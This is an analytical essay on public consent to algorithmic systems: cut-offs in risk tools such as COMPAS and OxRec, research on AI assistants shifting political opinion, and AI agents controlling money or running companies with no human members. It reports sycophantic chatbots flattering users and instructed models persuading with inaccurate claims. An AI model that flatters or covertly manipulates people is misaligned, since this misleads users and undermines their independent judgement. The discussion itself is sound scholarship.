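Even a spelling checker has values. It may default to American spellings or leave swear words out of its suggestions. A photo filter may smooth wrinkles and lighten skin by default, which implies a view of beauty that many people find offensive. Users who dislike these defaults can turn them off or switch programs, and neither program makes decisions about other people. The skin-lightening default deserves criticism, but it doesn't need a public vote, because complaints and competition are the ordinary ways to correct a product.

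Other narrow tools estimate something about a person to help someone else decide how to treat them. Courts use them to help decide who waits for trial in jail, employers to filter applications, banks to approve loans and welfare offices to pick out claims for checking. These tools need not be more capable than a spelling checker, and some are much simpler. But unlike the user of a spelling checker, the person being scored does not choose the tool, and a defendant cannot switch off the court's software.

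COMPAS, the best-known example, is a program that American courts use to help decide whom to detain before trial. Its owner, Northpointe (now Equivant), keeps its workings secret. According to *A Risk Assessment of a Pretrial Risk Assessment Tool* (2020), many jurisdictions wanted such tools in order to jail fewer people before trial, reduce bias among judges, or remedy the unfairness of cash bail, which favours defendants with money. The same paper describes the evidence of racial discrimination in COMPAS as a founding case for research on machine bias.

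### The value inside a cut-off

Before a court can act on a risk score, someone has to choose how high the score must be to detain a defendant. This choice depends on how bad it is to wrongly detain a defendant and how bad it is to wrongly release one.

Suppose that a wrongful detention, meaning the detention of someone who would not have offended, has a cost F. A missed offence, which happens when the court releases someone who then offends, has a cost M. If p is the probability that the defendant will offend, detention has an expected cost of (1 − p) × F, and release has an expected cost of p × M. Detention is the less costly option when

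p > F / (F + M).

A cut-off of 0.2 therefore treats a wrongful detention as a quarter as bad as a missed offence. Out of five defendants exactly at the cut-off, one would offend on average and four would not, so the court accepts four wrongful detentions to prevent one offence. Someone who thinks the two mistakes are equally bad would use 0.5, and someone who thinks a wrongful detention is four times worse would use 0.8. With these illustrative cut-offs, a defendant with a score of 0.3 would be jailed at 0.2 but released at 0.5 or 0.8, even if everyone agreed on the prediction. Better data about reoffending might change the score, but it cannot show how bad it is to jail a harmless person.

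The formula contains further value judgments. *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (2018) derives a rule of this kind for a decision-maker who is neutral about risk. But *Fairness in machine learning* (2020) points out that a decision-maker may be averse to risk, give extra weight to people who are badly off, or care about what people deserve. *Algorithmic decision making and the cost of fairness* (2017) instead attaches a cost to every detention, even of someone who would have offended, so a cut-off of 0.2 means that five detentions cost as much as one crime. The paper also assumes, for simplicity, that detention costs the same for everyone, although a month in jail is likely to do more harm to a single parent than to someone with no dependants.

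Fairness between groups also involves a choice between two policies, both of which have a claim to be fair. One is to detain the same share of harmless defendants in every racial group. In the paper's model, the best way to do this is to use a different cut-off for each group. The other is to seek the greatest overall benefit, which in the model means using one cut-off for everybody.

Real risk labels can imply a weighting of wrongful detention against violence that few people would defend if it were stated. According to *The Likelihood Ratio Wall* (2026), the label "high risk for violence" is correct in only 8 to 17 per cent of cases. A court that detained everyone with this label would detain about 6 to 13 people for each violent offence it prevented. On the formula above, this would be worthwhile only if a wrongful detention were at most a twelfth to a fifth as bad as the offence. The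 paper cites Stevenson and Mayson, who weighed the costs and benefits of pretrial detention and concluded that the probability of an offence should be well above 50 per cent to justify it. A label is not an order to detain, and the paper does not claim that the labels are unconstitutional, but a judge could understandably take "high risk" to mean a probability much higher than one in ten.

The same arithmetic applies to jobs, loans and benefits, but the institution may not bear the losses from both kinds of error. An employer with 300 applicants for one job loses very little by filtering out a good candidate, so a harsh cut-off suits it. A bank that turns down a reliable borrower loses some interest, while the borrower may lose a house. A welfare office that wrongly refuses a claim saves money, at least until someone appeals. If each institution counts only its own losses, it will set F far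 too low for the people it scores.

### Could the people it scores agree to it?

For consent to count, Stone and Mittelstadt argue, it has to be informed and voluntary, and automated decision systems often fail on both counts.

People often do not know that a system has scored them, so they cannot consent to it. Better disclosure would help, but explaining a model that combines millions of features is harder, and it is unclear how useful current explanation methods are to people who aren't experts. To be properly informed, a person may also need to know what data the model learned from, how the institution uses its output and what result someone like them is likely to get. Stone and Mittelstadt expect that some people will never be able or willing to learn enough.

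Agreement is not voluntary if there is no reasonable alternative. A defendant cannot choose another court. A borrower may find that every bank uses some kind of automated scoring. A family may live too far from any state school that admits pupils without an algorithm. People with little money or social standing have the fewest alternatives, so they would be the most likely to be subject to systems they had not validly consented to. Stone and Mittelstadt conclude that consent is suitable at best for low-stakes uses, where people who object can reasonably be expected to go without the service.

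This standard for informed consent may be too high. Patients consent to a general anaesthetic without understanding how it works, because they know the main risks and who is responsible. A loan applicant could perhaps give informed consent with only a list of the facts that count and a way to appeal. But these wouldn't give the applicant an alternative, and the lack of alternatives seems to be the more serious obstacle.

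However, defendants in criminal courts do not consent to the judge either, so if their lack of consent made a risk score illegitimate, it would also make the whole bail hearing illegitimate. The law entitles the judge to decide, so the natural question about COMPAS is whether that law also covers the software.

One could argue that society's existing consent to bank lending and bail hearings covers these tools. A bank that replaces its loan officers' hunches with a formula is still lending money under the same banking laws, and a court that consults a score is still holding a bail hearing. The loan officers' hunches also implied values for F and M. Judges without software must also decide how much risk is too much, and they may do so differently from one courtroom to the next, without stating a number that anyone could challenge. A tool's published cut-off is easier to challenge than the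 unstated thresholds of the people it assists.

COMPAS is Stone and Mittelstadt's main example of an outside company making policy. They argue that it in effect gave Northpointe some of the state's power over pretrial detention, while judges came to rely on assessments that made their own decisions more complex and opaque. The law had authorised the judges but not the company. Lazar adds that Northpointe's chief executive can influence bail decisions across many American jurisdictions by telling the engineers to prefer one understanding of fairness to another, whereas previously an individual had to go through the legislatures or the courts.

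The strength of this answer depends on what the vendor decides. A company has much less power if it supplies probabilities and a legislature sets the cut-off than if it supplies the words "low" and "high". Stone and Mittelstadt want elected bodies to set the limits and leave technical decisions to experts, much as parliaments regulate insurers without fixing each premium. But they use the balance between the two kinds of error as an example of something on which reasonable people will differ, since it depends on contested facts such as what prison does to someone's job, health and relationships. The cut-off sets that balance, though it can easily pass for a technical decision because it is a number in a piece of software.

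### The Dutch probation algorithm

A recent dispute in the Netherlands concerned OxRec, a tool far less secret than COMPAS. OxRec is a formula from the University of Oxford that estimates the chance that a person will reoffend within one or two years. Dutch probation officers, who advise prosecutors and judges about suspects and offenders, had used it since 2018. Its developers argued in *Prediction of violent reoffending in prisoners and individuals on probation* (Fazel, Wolf and colleagues, 2019) that criminal justice needs methods that are transparent and practical on a large scale, and they tested theirs on the records of about 15,400 Dutch offenders. The Dutch version uses 13 facts, including age, sex, drug misuse, income and a score for the person's neighbourhood. It adds up a weight for each fact and converts the total into a percentage and a label of low, medium or high risk. Officers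 had to fill it in whenever they gave advice, and used it about 43,500 times a year.

In early 2026 the Dutch Justice and Security Inspectorate published an audit called *Risicovol algoritmegebruik*, or "risky use of algorithms". The Inspectorate was worried because the government's use of algorithms had contributed to a scandal over childcare benefits and to indirect discrimination in checks on student grants.

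The audit found that the probation service had never used OxRec correctly. The software applied the formula for prisoners to people who were not in prison, and vice versa. It gave too little weight to drug misuse, and it treated everyone as free of severe mental illness because the Dutch data had not included that variable. To estimate the effect, the Inspectorate ran about 2.9 million possible combinations of answers through the faulty version and a correct one. The two versions gave different labels for general reoffending in about 21 per cent of them, and the faulty version's label was usually too low. Real offenders are not spread evenly over these combinations, so the share of people with a wrong label could be higher or lower.

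The audit also found that OxRec broke the law. The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights considers neighbourhood and income likely stand-ins for race or nationality. An agency may use them only under strict conditions, including showing that they substantially improve the predictions. The probation service had not shown this. When a professor, Gijs van Dijck, criticised the neighbourhood score in 2020, the service replied that it changed the results by only 0 to 2 per cent on average. This was a poor defence, because a variable that hardly affects the predictions can hardly improve them substantially. The service had also not done a privacy assessment that data protection law requires.

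The service paused OxRec on 12 February 2026. In Ministerie van Justitie en Veiligheid's *Beleidsreactie onderzoek Inspectie JenV naar gebruik van algoritmes bij de reclassering* (2026), a letter to parliament, the state secretary for justice attributed the decision to the audit's critical conclusions. Officers would keep giving advice, which colleagues would check in place of the score, and the service intended to bring OxRec back after making all the improvements. He regretted the wrong labels, but said that nobody could now tell whether they had changed any advice or any sentence.

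The main fault was that for about seven years the software did not run the formula Oxford's researchers had published. Secrecy was a lesser problem, since the formula was public and officers' reports stated the score. But a suspect who had read the research and agreed to the formula would have agreed to one that was not in use. Informed consent therefore requires both disclosure and someone to check that the disclosed system is the one in use.

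The tool also had some legal authority. A government decree on conditional release describes the use of risk-assessment algorithms, which supports the view that existing law can authorise a tool. But that authority did not cover every input the tool's designers had chosen.

The choice of cut-offs received less attention. OxRec's "high" label starts at 50 per cent for reoffending in general and 30 per cent for violence. In another tool, used for men suspected or convicted of sexual offences, the label starts at 19.6 per cent. A lower cut-off can make sense for a more serious offence, because M is larger. But OxRec's boundaries follow its developers' instructions. Officers using the other tool see the label without a percentage, which the Inspectorate thought could mislead them.

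Borrowing a cut-off from another country or purpose is also risky. *Prediction of violent reoffending in people released from prison in England* tested OxRec with a cut-off of 30 per cent for violence within a year. OxRec flagged 41 per cent of the people who did not reoffend violently in that time. The paper suggested giving flagged people priority for extra support. Unnecessary support does little harm, but the same error rate would be alarming if the flag led to detention.

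Probation officers could disagree with OxRec, and judges could disagree with the officers, but the officers' conclusions matched the score 78 per cent of the time. This may only mean that both were often right, but the probation service also encouraged officers to defer to the score. Officers had to give reasons for departing from it, and the software prompted them for their conclusion immediately after showing it. They heard in a training podcast that their own judgment was as reliable as tossing a coin. Some officers told the Inspectorate that they gave the score the same weight as their own assessment.

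### Why low capability is not enough

OxRec ranks near the bottom of any scale of capability or autonomy. It does one job, acts only through people and makes calculations that a clerk could do with a calculator. Yet it influenced tens of thousands of official assessments a year of people who could not refuse it. Limited ability and close human involvement are therefore not enough to make a system a product choice. The spelling checker is a product choice because the person affected by its mistakes can stop using it, so it passes the exit test and gives nobody power over anyone else.

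The Dutch case is weaker evidence that such tools need *new* consent. The service paused OxRec because of faulty software and breaches of the law, not because the public had never agreed on how to weigh a wrongful detention against a missed offence. If a law made by elected representatives already covers the tool's purpose, inputs and cut-offs, and somebody checks that the software complies, society may already have given all the consent needed.

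Low capability does make that consent easier to obtain. OxRec's thirteen inputs and few cut-offs fit on one page, and a parliamentary committee could debate them all in an afternoon. The committee could also reverse its decision, because officers can give advice without the tool. However, the service took seven months to pause OxRec after the Inspectorate's first warning in July 2025.

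## What changes when an assistant can change people's minds?

OxRec affected offenders through probation officers, who knew they were reading a risk score and could disagree with it. An assistant such as ChatGPT also affects the world through the people who read its output, but someone asking about history or how to word a letter may not realise when the answer favours one side.

The argument for treating this as more than a product choice has four steps. First, an assistant leans one way on a contested question. Second, it moves some of its users in that direction. Third, those users vote, buy things and talk to other people. Fourth, as a result, people who never used the assistant live under laws and customs it helped bring about. Any step could fail. The assistant might have no consistent lean, its users might ignore it, their opinions might not affect what they do, or the effects might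 cancel out across the population.

### Which way assistants lean

Rozado (2024), in *The political preferences of LLMs*, gave 11 political orientation tests to 24 conversational models, and most of the models scored left of centre. He could also move a model to a chosen place on the political spectrum by training it on a modest amount of political text, so a developer could do the same. But few users ask a chatbot to fill in a political questionnaire, and a model's stated values are weak evidence of how it behaves.

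An experiment on history summaries is closer to ordinary use. In *How latent and prompting biases in AI-generated historical narratives influence opinions*, Shu, Karell and colleagues (2026) had 1,912 Americans read about the 1919 Seattle general strike and a series of student protests in 1968. Some read Wikipedia's account and others read a summary by GPT-4o, an OpenAI model. The summaries were accurate, and nobody had told the model to persuade anyone. Readers then gave their opinions on related issues, such as whether strikes are appropriate, on a scale from 1 (extremely conservative) to 5 (extremely liberal). The average was 3.47 after Wikipedia and 3.57 after GPT-4o. The difference is small, and the researchers could not detect it when they looked at liberals, moderates and conservatives separately.

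The result also compares two sources, neither of which is a neutral standard. *Grokipedia vs Wikipedia* (2026) used language models to rate the neutrality of Wikipedia and Grokipedia, its AI-written rival from Elon Musk's company xAI. The models rated Wikipedia as too favorable to socially liberal politicians and Grokipedia as too favorable to economically right-wing ones. All of them, including xAI's own model, rated Grokipedia as the less neutral of the two.

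Assistants may mostly lean towards whoever is using them. *Beyond the Monolithic Interface* (2026) cites evidence that sycophantic chatbots, which flatter their users, endorse users' opinions almost 50 per cent more than other people do. That alone would entrench existing opinions without pushing the public in any one direction. But in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026), talking to a measurably sycophantic chatbot brought opposed groups slightly closer together. People who began on the high side of a decision came down by 11 per cent of a standard deviation, and people on the low side went up by 10 per cent. Such shifts make a population more uniform but barely change its average view unless one group is much larger than the other. The argument requires assistants to lean the same way with most users, and the evidence that they do is suggestive at best.

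### How far a conversation moves people

There is much better evidence that assistants can persuade when someone tells them to. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 76,977 British adults and 19 models, covering 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, discussed it with a model trying to persuade them, then rated it again. On average, the conversation moved them 9.4 points further than a control group. The researchers estimated that the best combination of model, instructions and training would move people 15.9 points. Telling the model to use facts and evidence worked better than telling it to use stories or appeal to the participant's morals, and tailoring the argument to the individual added less than one point.

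Nine points is hard to judge without knowing how persuasive people are. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), a preprint from June 2026 that has since been revised, compared AI models with human persuaders on 10 British policy questions. Participants chatted by text and did not know whether their partner was a person. The whole project, including a later experiment on donations, covered 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people.

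| Human persuaders | Experience or preparation | Shift caused, in points | AI's lead, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 132 random members of the public | None | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 87 selected members of the public | Did best in a tournament of 1,154 people | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 56 elite debaters | About 8 hours of paid research | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| 43 of the same debaters, after coaching | About 8 more hours, practising with the AI that beat them | 9.7 | 4.1 |
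| 19 professional canvassers | Typically about 10,000 conversations in their careers | 6.9 | 5.9 |

The debaters chose the issues and could win up to £1,000, but they still lost to the AI, apparently because it was faster. A debater took about 95 seconds to write a 54-word reply, while the AI wrote 294 words in less than a second. When the researchers limited the AI to human speed and length, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. The limit also cut the number of checkable claims the AI made in each conversation from about 37 to 12.

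Accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally persuasive, and participants' suspicion that their partner was lying was almost uncorrelated (0.05) with how much of what it said was false. In the 2025 experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues found that the changes in training and instructions that made models more persuasive tended to make them less accurate. About 30 per cent of claims were inaccurate in the most persuasive conditions, compared with 16 per cent on average.

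Most of the persuasive effect fades. In the 2025 study, between 36 and 42 per cent of GPT-4o's effect remained after one month. Five to ten months after the contest with human experts, Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again, and 2,782 rated the same issues. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero. The researchers had not registered this follow-up in advance, so it deserves a little less confidence than the main results. Still, nearly two points is a surprising amount to remain from a single chat that typically lasted 14 minutes.

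Opinions about candidates seem harder to move than opinions about policies. *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, 2025) reports experiments around real elections in the United States, Canada and Poland, and a Massachusetts ballot measure on psychedelic drugs. The American presidential experiment assigned more than 2,000 people to a chatbot that favoured either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. About six minutes with the pro-Harris chatbot moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her, according to *AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion* (Bailey and Torres, 2025). This is less than half the average effect in the British policy experiments, though the scales may not be comparable. Lin and colleagues found that the chatbots' effects were larger than those of typical video adverts, and that about a third of the effect remained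 more than a month later. The participants knew that the AI would try to persuade them, so it is unclear whether the results would carry over to a real campaign (Nature Asia, 2025).

### Influence that people do not notice

Writing aids can influence people without appearing to argue with them. For *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (2023), Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues asked 1,506 people to write a post about whether social media is good for society. Some had an assistant whose suggestions favoured one side. The suggestions changed both the opinions in their posts, as rated by 500 independent judges, and the opinions they gave in a survey afterwards. Most participants did not notice the bias, according to AIhub's *Writing with AI help can shift your opinions* (2023). Mor Naaman, one of the researchers, said that writing with an assistant does not feel like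 being persuaded, because people think they are expressing their own thoughts.

Naaman, Sterling Williams-Ceci and others followed this up with two more experiments, published in *Science Advances* in March 2026. An earlier version, *Bias in AI Autocomplete Suggestions Leads to Attitude Shift on Societal Issues*, describes how 2,582 people wrote about contested issues while a biased assistant suggested ways to finish their sentences. Their attitudes moved towards the assistant's position, and again most were unaware of the bias. Particle.news' summary, *Biased AI Autocomplete Can Shift Opinions, Peer-Reviewed Study Finds*, puts the shift at about half a point on a 1-to-5 scale.

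Scientific American reports that attitudes shifted even among people who did not use any of the suggested text. Warning people about the bias before or after they wrote did not help, according to Digital Watch's *Biased AI suggestions shift societal attitudes*, so labeling a biased assistant may not be enough. However, the researchers deliberately biased these assistants, so the experiments show how bias can affect users but not how many real assistants are biased.

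### From users to everyone else

A change of opinion affects other people only if someone acts on it. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments with 14,779 people, in which conversations with AI raised the signing of real petitions by 19.7 percentage points. But the researchers found no correlation between how much a conversation changed people's attitudes and how much it changed their behaviour. A shift in attitudes therefore shouldn't be converted directly into votes, since the effect on voting might be larger or smaller.

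The contest with human experts also included a test with real money. Participants talked to an AI or to one of 18 professional fundraisers about the charity Save the Children, and could then donate any part of a £1 bonus. Compared with an unrelated chat, the AI raised the average donation by about 21 pence and the fundraisers raised it by about 7 pence. Hackenburg and colleagues offered participants another £1 some months later and no longer detected an effect from either.

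Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues* reports that one issue in the writing experiments was whether people convicted of serious crimes should be able to vote. A prisoner with no internet access could gain or lose the vote because an assistant shifted other people's opinions. He is a third party, with no way to persuade the assistant's users that it misled them.

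Voters always affect other people, and a law doesn't seem to become illegitimate because some of them had bad reasons for supporting it. The prisoner's better complaint is about power, because whoever sets the assistant's lean has influence over his life that nobody gave them. How serious that complaint is depends largely on how many users the assistant has.

### One point among twenty million people

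Suppose a country has 40 million voters, half of them use the same assistant, and its lean causes one user in a hundred to switch to the side it favours. Those 200,000 people each take a vote from one side and give it to the other, so the gap changes by 400,000 votes, or one percentage point. An equally persuasive newspaper columnist with 200,000 readers changes 2,000 minds and moves the gap by 4,000 votes, or 0.01 points. If the favoured side is half a point behind, the assistant can make it win, which the columnist almost certainly can't do.

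There are many columnists, though. A hundred of them with separate readers would also reach 20 million people. If 55 leaned one way and 45 the other, most of their influence would cancel out and the net change would be 20,000 minds, a tenth of the assistant's. If all hundred leaned the same way, they would match the assistant exactly. In general,

net change = audience × share persuaded × (share of audience hearing one side − share hearing the other).

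The assistant is powerful in this example because its whole audience hears the same side.

The one per cent is an assumption, and experiments cannot simply supply a better number because they mostly measure average agreement on a scale, which can rise by a point without anyone changing sides. The calculation also assumes that users vote as often as other people, that nobody argues them out of their new opinions, and that those opinions last until the election. If people returned to their old opinions at the rate Hackenburg and colleagues found in their follow-up, only about 28,000 of the 200,000 would still hold their new ones after five to ten months.

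The most doubtful assumption is that exposure in a trial resembles ordinary use. Researchers paid the participants, chose a political topic and usually told the model to persuade them. Most people who open a chatbot to plan a holiday will never have a conversation like that. Hackenburg and colleagues acknowledge that the conditions that made AI most persuasive are hard to reproduce outside a paid survey.

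On the other hand, a trial usually involves one or a few conversations, while ordinary use may go on for years. Daniel Karell, the senior author of the history experiment, thinks its modest effects could compound in people who often ask chatbots for facts, according to Yale University's *AI's hidden bias* (2026). *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* offers some support, since people who repeatedly interacted with biased AI systems became more biased themselves. But nobody has measured the political effect of years of ordinary use, which we would need to know for the calculation.

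### When approval comes after persuasion

Suppose schools across a country use one assistant for a year, and the country then votes on whether to keep it. Without the assistant's influence, 49 per cent would have voted to keep it. But its answers have made people slightly more favourable to AI in schools, so 51 per cent vote yes. The assistant has helped produce the majority that approved it, even though nobody cheated.

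A persuasive assistant can make people's approval weaker evidence that it suits them, even when the approval is real. Risk scores raise this problem much less sharply. Approval is good evidence only if people would probably have rejected a system that did not suit them. Suppose a public would approve a suitable system 90 per cent of the time and an unsuitable one 30 per cent of the time. Its approval would then triple the odds that the system is suitable (90 ÷ 30). If the system's influence raised the second figure to 80 per cent, the same approval would increase the odds by only an eighth (90 ÷ 80).

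Persuasion can also make people's approval better evidence that a system is good. An assistant that gave people accurate information about its own faults would make them more likely to reject a bad system. Argyle, in *Political persuasion by artificial intelligence*, notes that democratic governments gain and keep their authority through persuasion, but that this ideal works only if people can consider reliable information about many positions. The finding that false claims persuade about as well as true ones suggests that we cannot count on AI persuasion to improve people's judgement.

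These experiments tested persuasion about policies, candidates and charities, not whether an assistant can talk people into approving of the assistant itself. The nearest evidence concerns flattery. *Beyond the Monolithic Interface* reports that users consistently trust and prefer sycophantic chatbots, so a satisfaction survey may partly measure how much a system agrees with its respondents.

Schools are the hardest counterexample. They teach children to value democracy, and those children later vote on how to run the schools. Children have little choice about attending, and they absorb far more from their teachers than an adult does from a 14-minute chat. If people's approval of an institution never counted once it had influenced them, hardly any public institution could have consent. So the argument must depend on the kind of influence. Pupils have many teachers who disagree with one another,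 and parents who may disagree with all of them. In most democracies, the curriculum is also public, and elected bodies can change it.

Advertising is easier to distinguish, because people usually recognise an advert and know what the advertiser wants. A company's adverts also compete with its rivals' adverts. We tend to think hidden adverts need stricter rules, and a biased writing aid is more like a hidden advert than an open one.

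Newspapers are the closest comparison, since they combine facts with a political lean and many readers never notice the framing. But every reader of a newspaper can see the same article, so critics can quote it and rivals can answer it. Readers can also see if an editor suddenly changes the paper's politics. An assistant's conversations, by contrast, are private and different for each user. Outsiders also have limited insight into how the major providers configure their assistants or how often they change them, according to *Playing with the dials of belief*.

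These comparisons suggest that people's approval of a persuasive assistant deserves more weight when they can find out about its influence and hear other views before judging it. Asking people who do not use the assistant would also help, because it has not influenced them directly.

### Choice, resistance and free speech

The exit test is again a good answer when an assistant has a modest audience and is open about its lean, because people can choose a different one. A conservative who finds one chatbot too liberal can use another, just as readers choose newspapers, and someone who wants a socialist or a Catholic assistant should be able to have one. The test works less well when users do not notice the lean, because they have no reason to leave.

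People also resist an assistant more when they are warned that it is biased against them. DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026), in *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, had ChatGPT try to talk 2,144 Americans out of economic beliefs that most academic economists reject. Without a warning, agreement with the belief fell by 1.20 points on a scale from 0 to 4. Among people who first read a strong warning that ChatGPT was biased against their party, it fell by 0.86 points, or 28 per cent less. Those people also wrote more and argued back more.

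The warning helped people resist, but nearly three quarters of the effect remained. The resistance may not have been a benefit, because ChatGPT was defending the experts' view and the warning helped people keep beliefs that are probably wrong. Warnings may work better against an open argument than against suggested text, because people know there is something to argue with. Resistance also varied in *A Crowdsourced Study of ChatBot Influence in Value-Driven Decision Making Scenarios* (2025), which had 336 participants. People with moderate views seemed easier to convince, while some with extreme views became more entrenched. This could matter in close elections, which moderates often decide.

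The free speech objection is more serious. If society must approve an assistant's political lean, some official has to decide which leans are acceptable, and that official works for a government that wants to win the next election. A government that controlled what assistants could say about it would also influence how voters judge it. The assistant poses the same problem, but a government also has police to enforce its rules. DiGiuseppe and Robison mention President Trump's order "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government", whose title refers to the government's own use of AI. A government may reasonably be choosy about what it buys, but applying the same standard to the assistants that citizens use at home would be censorship, whichever party wrote it.

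Nor could the official avoid the problem by requiring neutrality. The dispute between Wikipedia and Grokipedia is partly about what a neutral account would look like. The free-speech objection therefore seems decisive against a public vote on each assistant's opinions. It has much less force against rules on concealment, such as a duty to disclose a deliberate lean, because a socialist assistant and a conservative one could both comply. (The European Union and some developers treat harmful manipulation as a separate category of risk, but a slight lean in an accurate history summary is a long way from that.)

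Market concentration weakens the reply from choice much more than it weakens the objection from free speech. If the 20 million users in the earlier example divide equally among five assistants, three leaning one way and two the other, the net change falls from 200,000 minds to 40,000. If one assistant has 80 per cent of the users and a rival with the opposite lean has the rest, the net change is 120,000. If all five assistants lean the same way, it is 200,000, the same as with a single assistant. Rozado's results make this last case a real possibility, because most of the models he tested leaned in the same direction.

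Concentration also matters when campaigns use AI to persuade. Hackenburg and colleagues note that even if both sides had equal access to the best models, the companies that built them could tilt the result by deciding which positions the models would argue for. Smaller models partly reduce that power. In the 2025 experiments, extra training raised the effect of a small open model from about 6 points to 9, making it at least as persuasive as one version of GPT-4o. That would help a small charity compete with a large company, but it would help a propagandist just as much, and no single developer could stop either of them.

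If one assistant dominates, researchers also have a harder time telling whether the public formed its approval independently of the assistant. When several assistants lean in different directions and many people use none, researchers can compare the opinions of these groups. If nearly everyone uses the same assistant, there are few non-users to compare with, and those few are likely to be unusual in other ways.

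## What changes when an agent acts alone and holds resources?

An assistant that prefers flats to car parks has to convince somebody before anything changes. An agent running a town's largest property company could order the company's car parks converted into flats, and residents who disagreed might not find out until work began. The company's owner may have given the agent permission to do this, but the residents have not, so it matters how much one person's permission can authorize.

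### What a user's permission covers

Under the law of agency, a principal authorises an agent to act on their behalf within some scope, and whatever the agent agrees to within that scope binds the principal. Suppose you send an employee to buy a used van for up to £8,000. If she agrees to pay £7,500, you owe the seller £7,500, even if you don't like the van. If she agrees to pay £12,000, you generally owe nothing, unless you led the seller to believe she could spend that much or you accept the deal afterwards.

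Permission also makes the principal answerable. An employer usually has to pay for harm that an employee carelessly causes in the course of the job, even if the employer never wanted it. But a principal can't give an agent rights that the principal lacks. You can't authorise your employee to drive a van across a neighbour's garden, because the garden isn't yours. If she does it on your orders, the neighbour can sue both of you.

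An AI agent is not an agent in this legal sense. The American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of Agency* (2006), an influential summary of American law, treats computer programs as instruments of the people who use them, even when a program malfunctions in a way nobody foresaw. The neighbour therefore has one fewer person to sue. Software also lacks the savings, driving licence and fear of prosecution that give the employee reasons to refuse a bad order.

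Obligations to strangers are less clear. *Consent as a Foundation for Responsible Autonomy* (Singh, 2022) suggests that, ideally, a software agent's action must have the consent of everyone it might adversely affect.

That ideal would forbid too much, including driving a car, since no driver can ask every pedestrian first. Agency law requires a stranger's consent only where the action would otherwise violate the stranger's rights. An agent that outbids a rival buyer for a flat leaves the rival worse off but doesn't need the rival's consent, because the rival had no right to the flat. This rule is more workable, but legislatures and courts drew up those rights with human buyers in mind. An agent that bids for every flat in a city within the same second may violate nobody's rights, and it is unlikely that anyone ever considered whether the law should treat such bidding as a violation.

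### Four ways for an agent to hold resources

| Arrangement | Whose money is it? | Who can overrule the agent? | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spending under a limit | The user's | The user, at any purchase | Possible now |
| Managing a fund with wide discretion | The client's | The client, usually afterwards | Firms delegate parts of the work |
| Running a company with no effective human manager | The company's | Nobody, or an owner with little to do | Arguably lawful in some US states; Delaware has a draft bill |
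| Owning property itself | The agent's | Only a court or legislature | US law does not recognise it |

*The Rights Monster* (Hoel and Aguirre, working paper, November 2026) lists making payments and entering into agreements among the things AI systems can already do. *Ensuring AI-run businesses follow the law* (Gervais and Nay, 2023) noted earlier that companies had already handed part of their financial operations to AI.

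A spending limit protects the user from a large loss and also restricts how much the agent's values can affect anyone else. Suppose a shopping agent has £100 a week, and its user specifies how to spend £80 of it. The agent's preference for the cheapest eggs, whatever the hens' conditions, then governs at most £20. Now suppose an agent manages £2 billion, with instructions to maximise returns within the law, and has discretion over 90 per cent of it. Its priorities now govern £1.8 billion. It may decide which companies can afford to expand and how soon landlords evict tenants who fall behind on rent, and the client may have no opinion on either.

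The client can still dismiss the agent, which gives some protection against eccentric values. If an agent refused to invest in any company with a blue logo, it would lose money and the client would dismiss it. But the client has no financial reason to object to a priority that raises returns at the tenants' expense.

Zheng and colleagues describe how responsibility shifts as an agent gets more discretion. When people supervise an agent's steps, they can catch unwanted actions. When they set only its goals and constraints, failures more often come from the design. When they set only general policies, the organisation has delegated its authority, and a failure reflects a gap in accountability. Zheng and colleagues expect most agents to remain under closer supervision. But the organisation chooses the level of supervision, so the tenants have no more say than the chemical plant's neighbours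 did.

Ownership also affects who keeps the gains. A fund's profits go to its clients, who spend them, give them away or leave them to heirs. An agent that owned its money could reinvest all of it and would never have to divide it among heirs. If it started with £1 million and earned 5 per cent a year after inflation, it would have about £11 million after 50 years and £130 million after a century.

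This worry has a medieval precedent. Hoel and Aguirre trace the idea of a fictional legal person to Pope Innocent IV's commentary of 1250, which described how monasteries could have rights. Monasteries did not die, and they tended to keep the land they acquired. In 1279 and 1290, Edward I of England restricted further gifts of land to them through the statutes of mortmain, or "dead hand". Modern companies can also last indefinitely, but they normally have human shareholders who take the profits and can replace the managers.

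### Companies without people

Shawn Bayern, a law professor at Florida State University, argues in *The Implications of Modern Business-Entity Law for the Regulation of Autonomous Systems* (2016) that software can already run a company by itself. The founder of a limited liability company (LLC) can write almost any rules into its operating agreement. An enforceable agreement can require the company to follow a particular program's outputs, which gives those outputs legal effect. The founder puts money into the company and then withdraws, leaving it with no members (the owners of an LLC). The company can still own property and make contracts, so in practice the program can too.

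*In the Company of Robots* (Bayern, 2021) points out that the method works regardless of how intelligent the software is. If a state objects to a company with no members, the founder could set up two companies, make each the only member of the other, and leave both.

Bayern (2019), in *Are Autonomous Entities Possible?*, rejects the natural objection that a court would find some way to stop this, whether the objection rests on the strangeness of the result, fear of robots or the idea that law exists for humans. Elsewhere, Bayern (2019) asks what real difference there is between an LLC with no members and one with thousands of members who can act only if they all agree. Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez (2026), writing in Fortune, recall a 2023 essay that Nay co-wrote, which made the more cautious claim that nothing in several states' laws clearly prevents an AI agent from operating a company with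 no human in charge.

Even if Bayern reads the statutes correctly, the statutes are poor evidence that society has agreed to companies of this kind. Gervais and Nay note that a company might have no members because, for example, all the partners have died, and they think legislators probably did not have AI in mind. As Stone and Mittelstadt argued about outside vendors, authority given to one party does not automatically pass to another.

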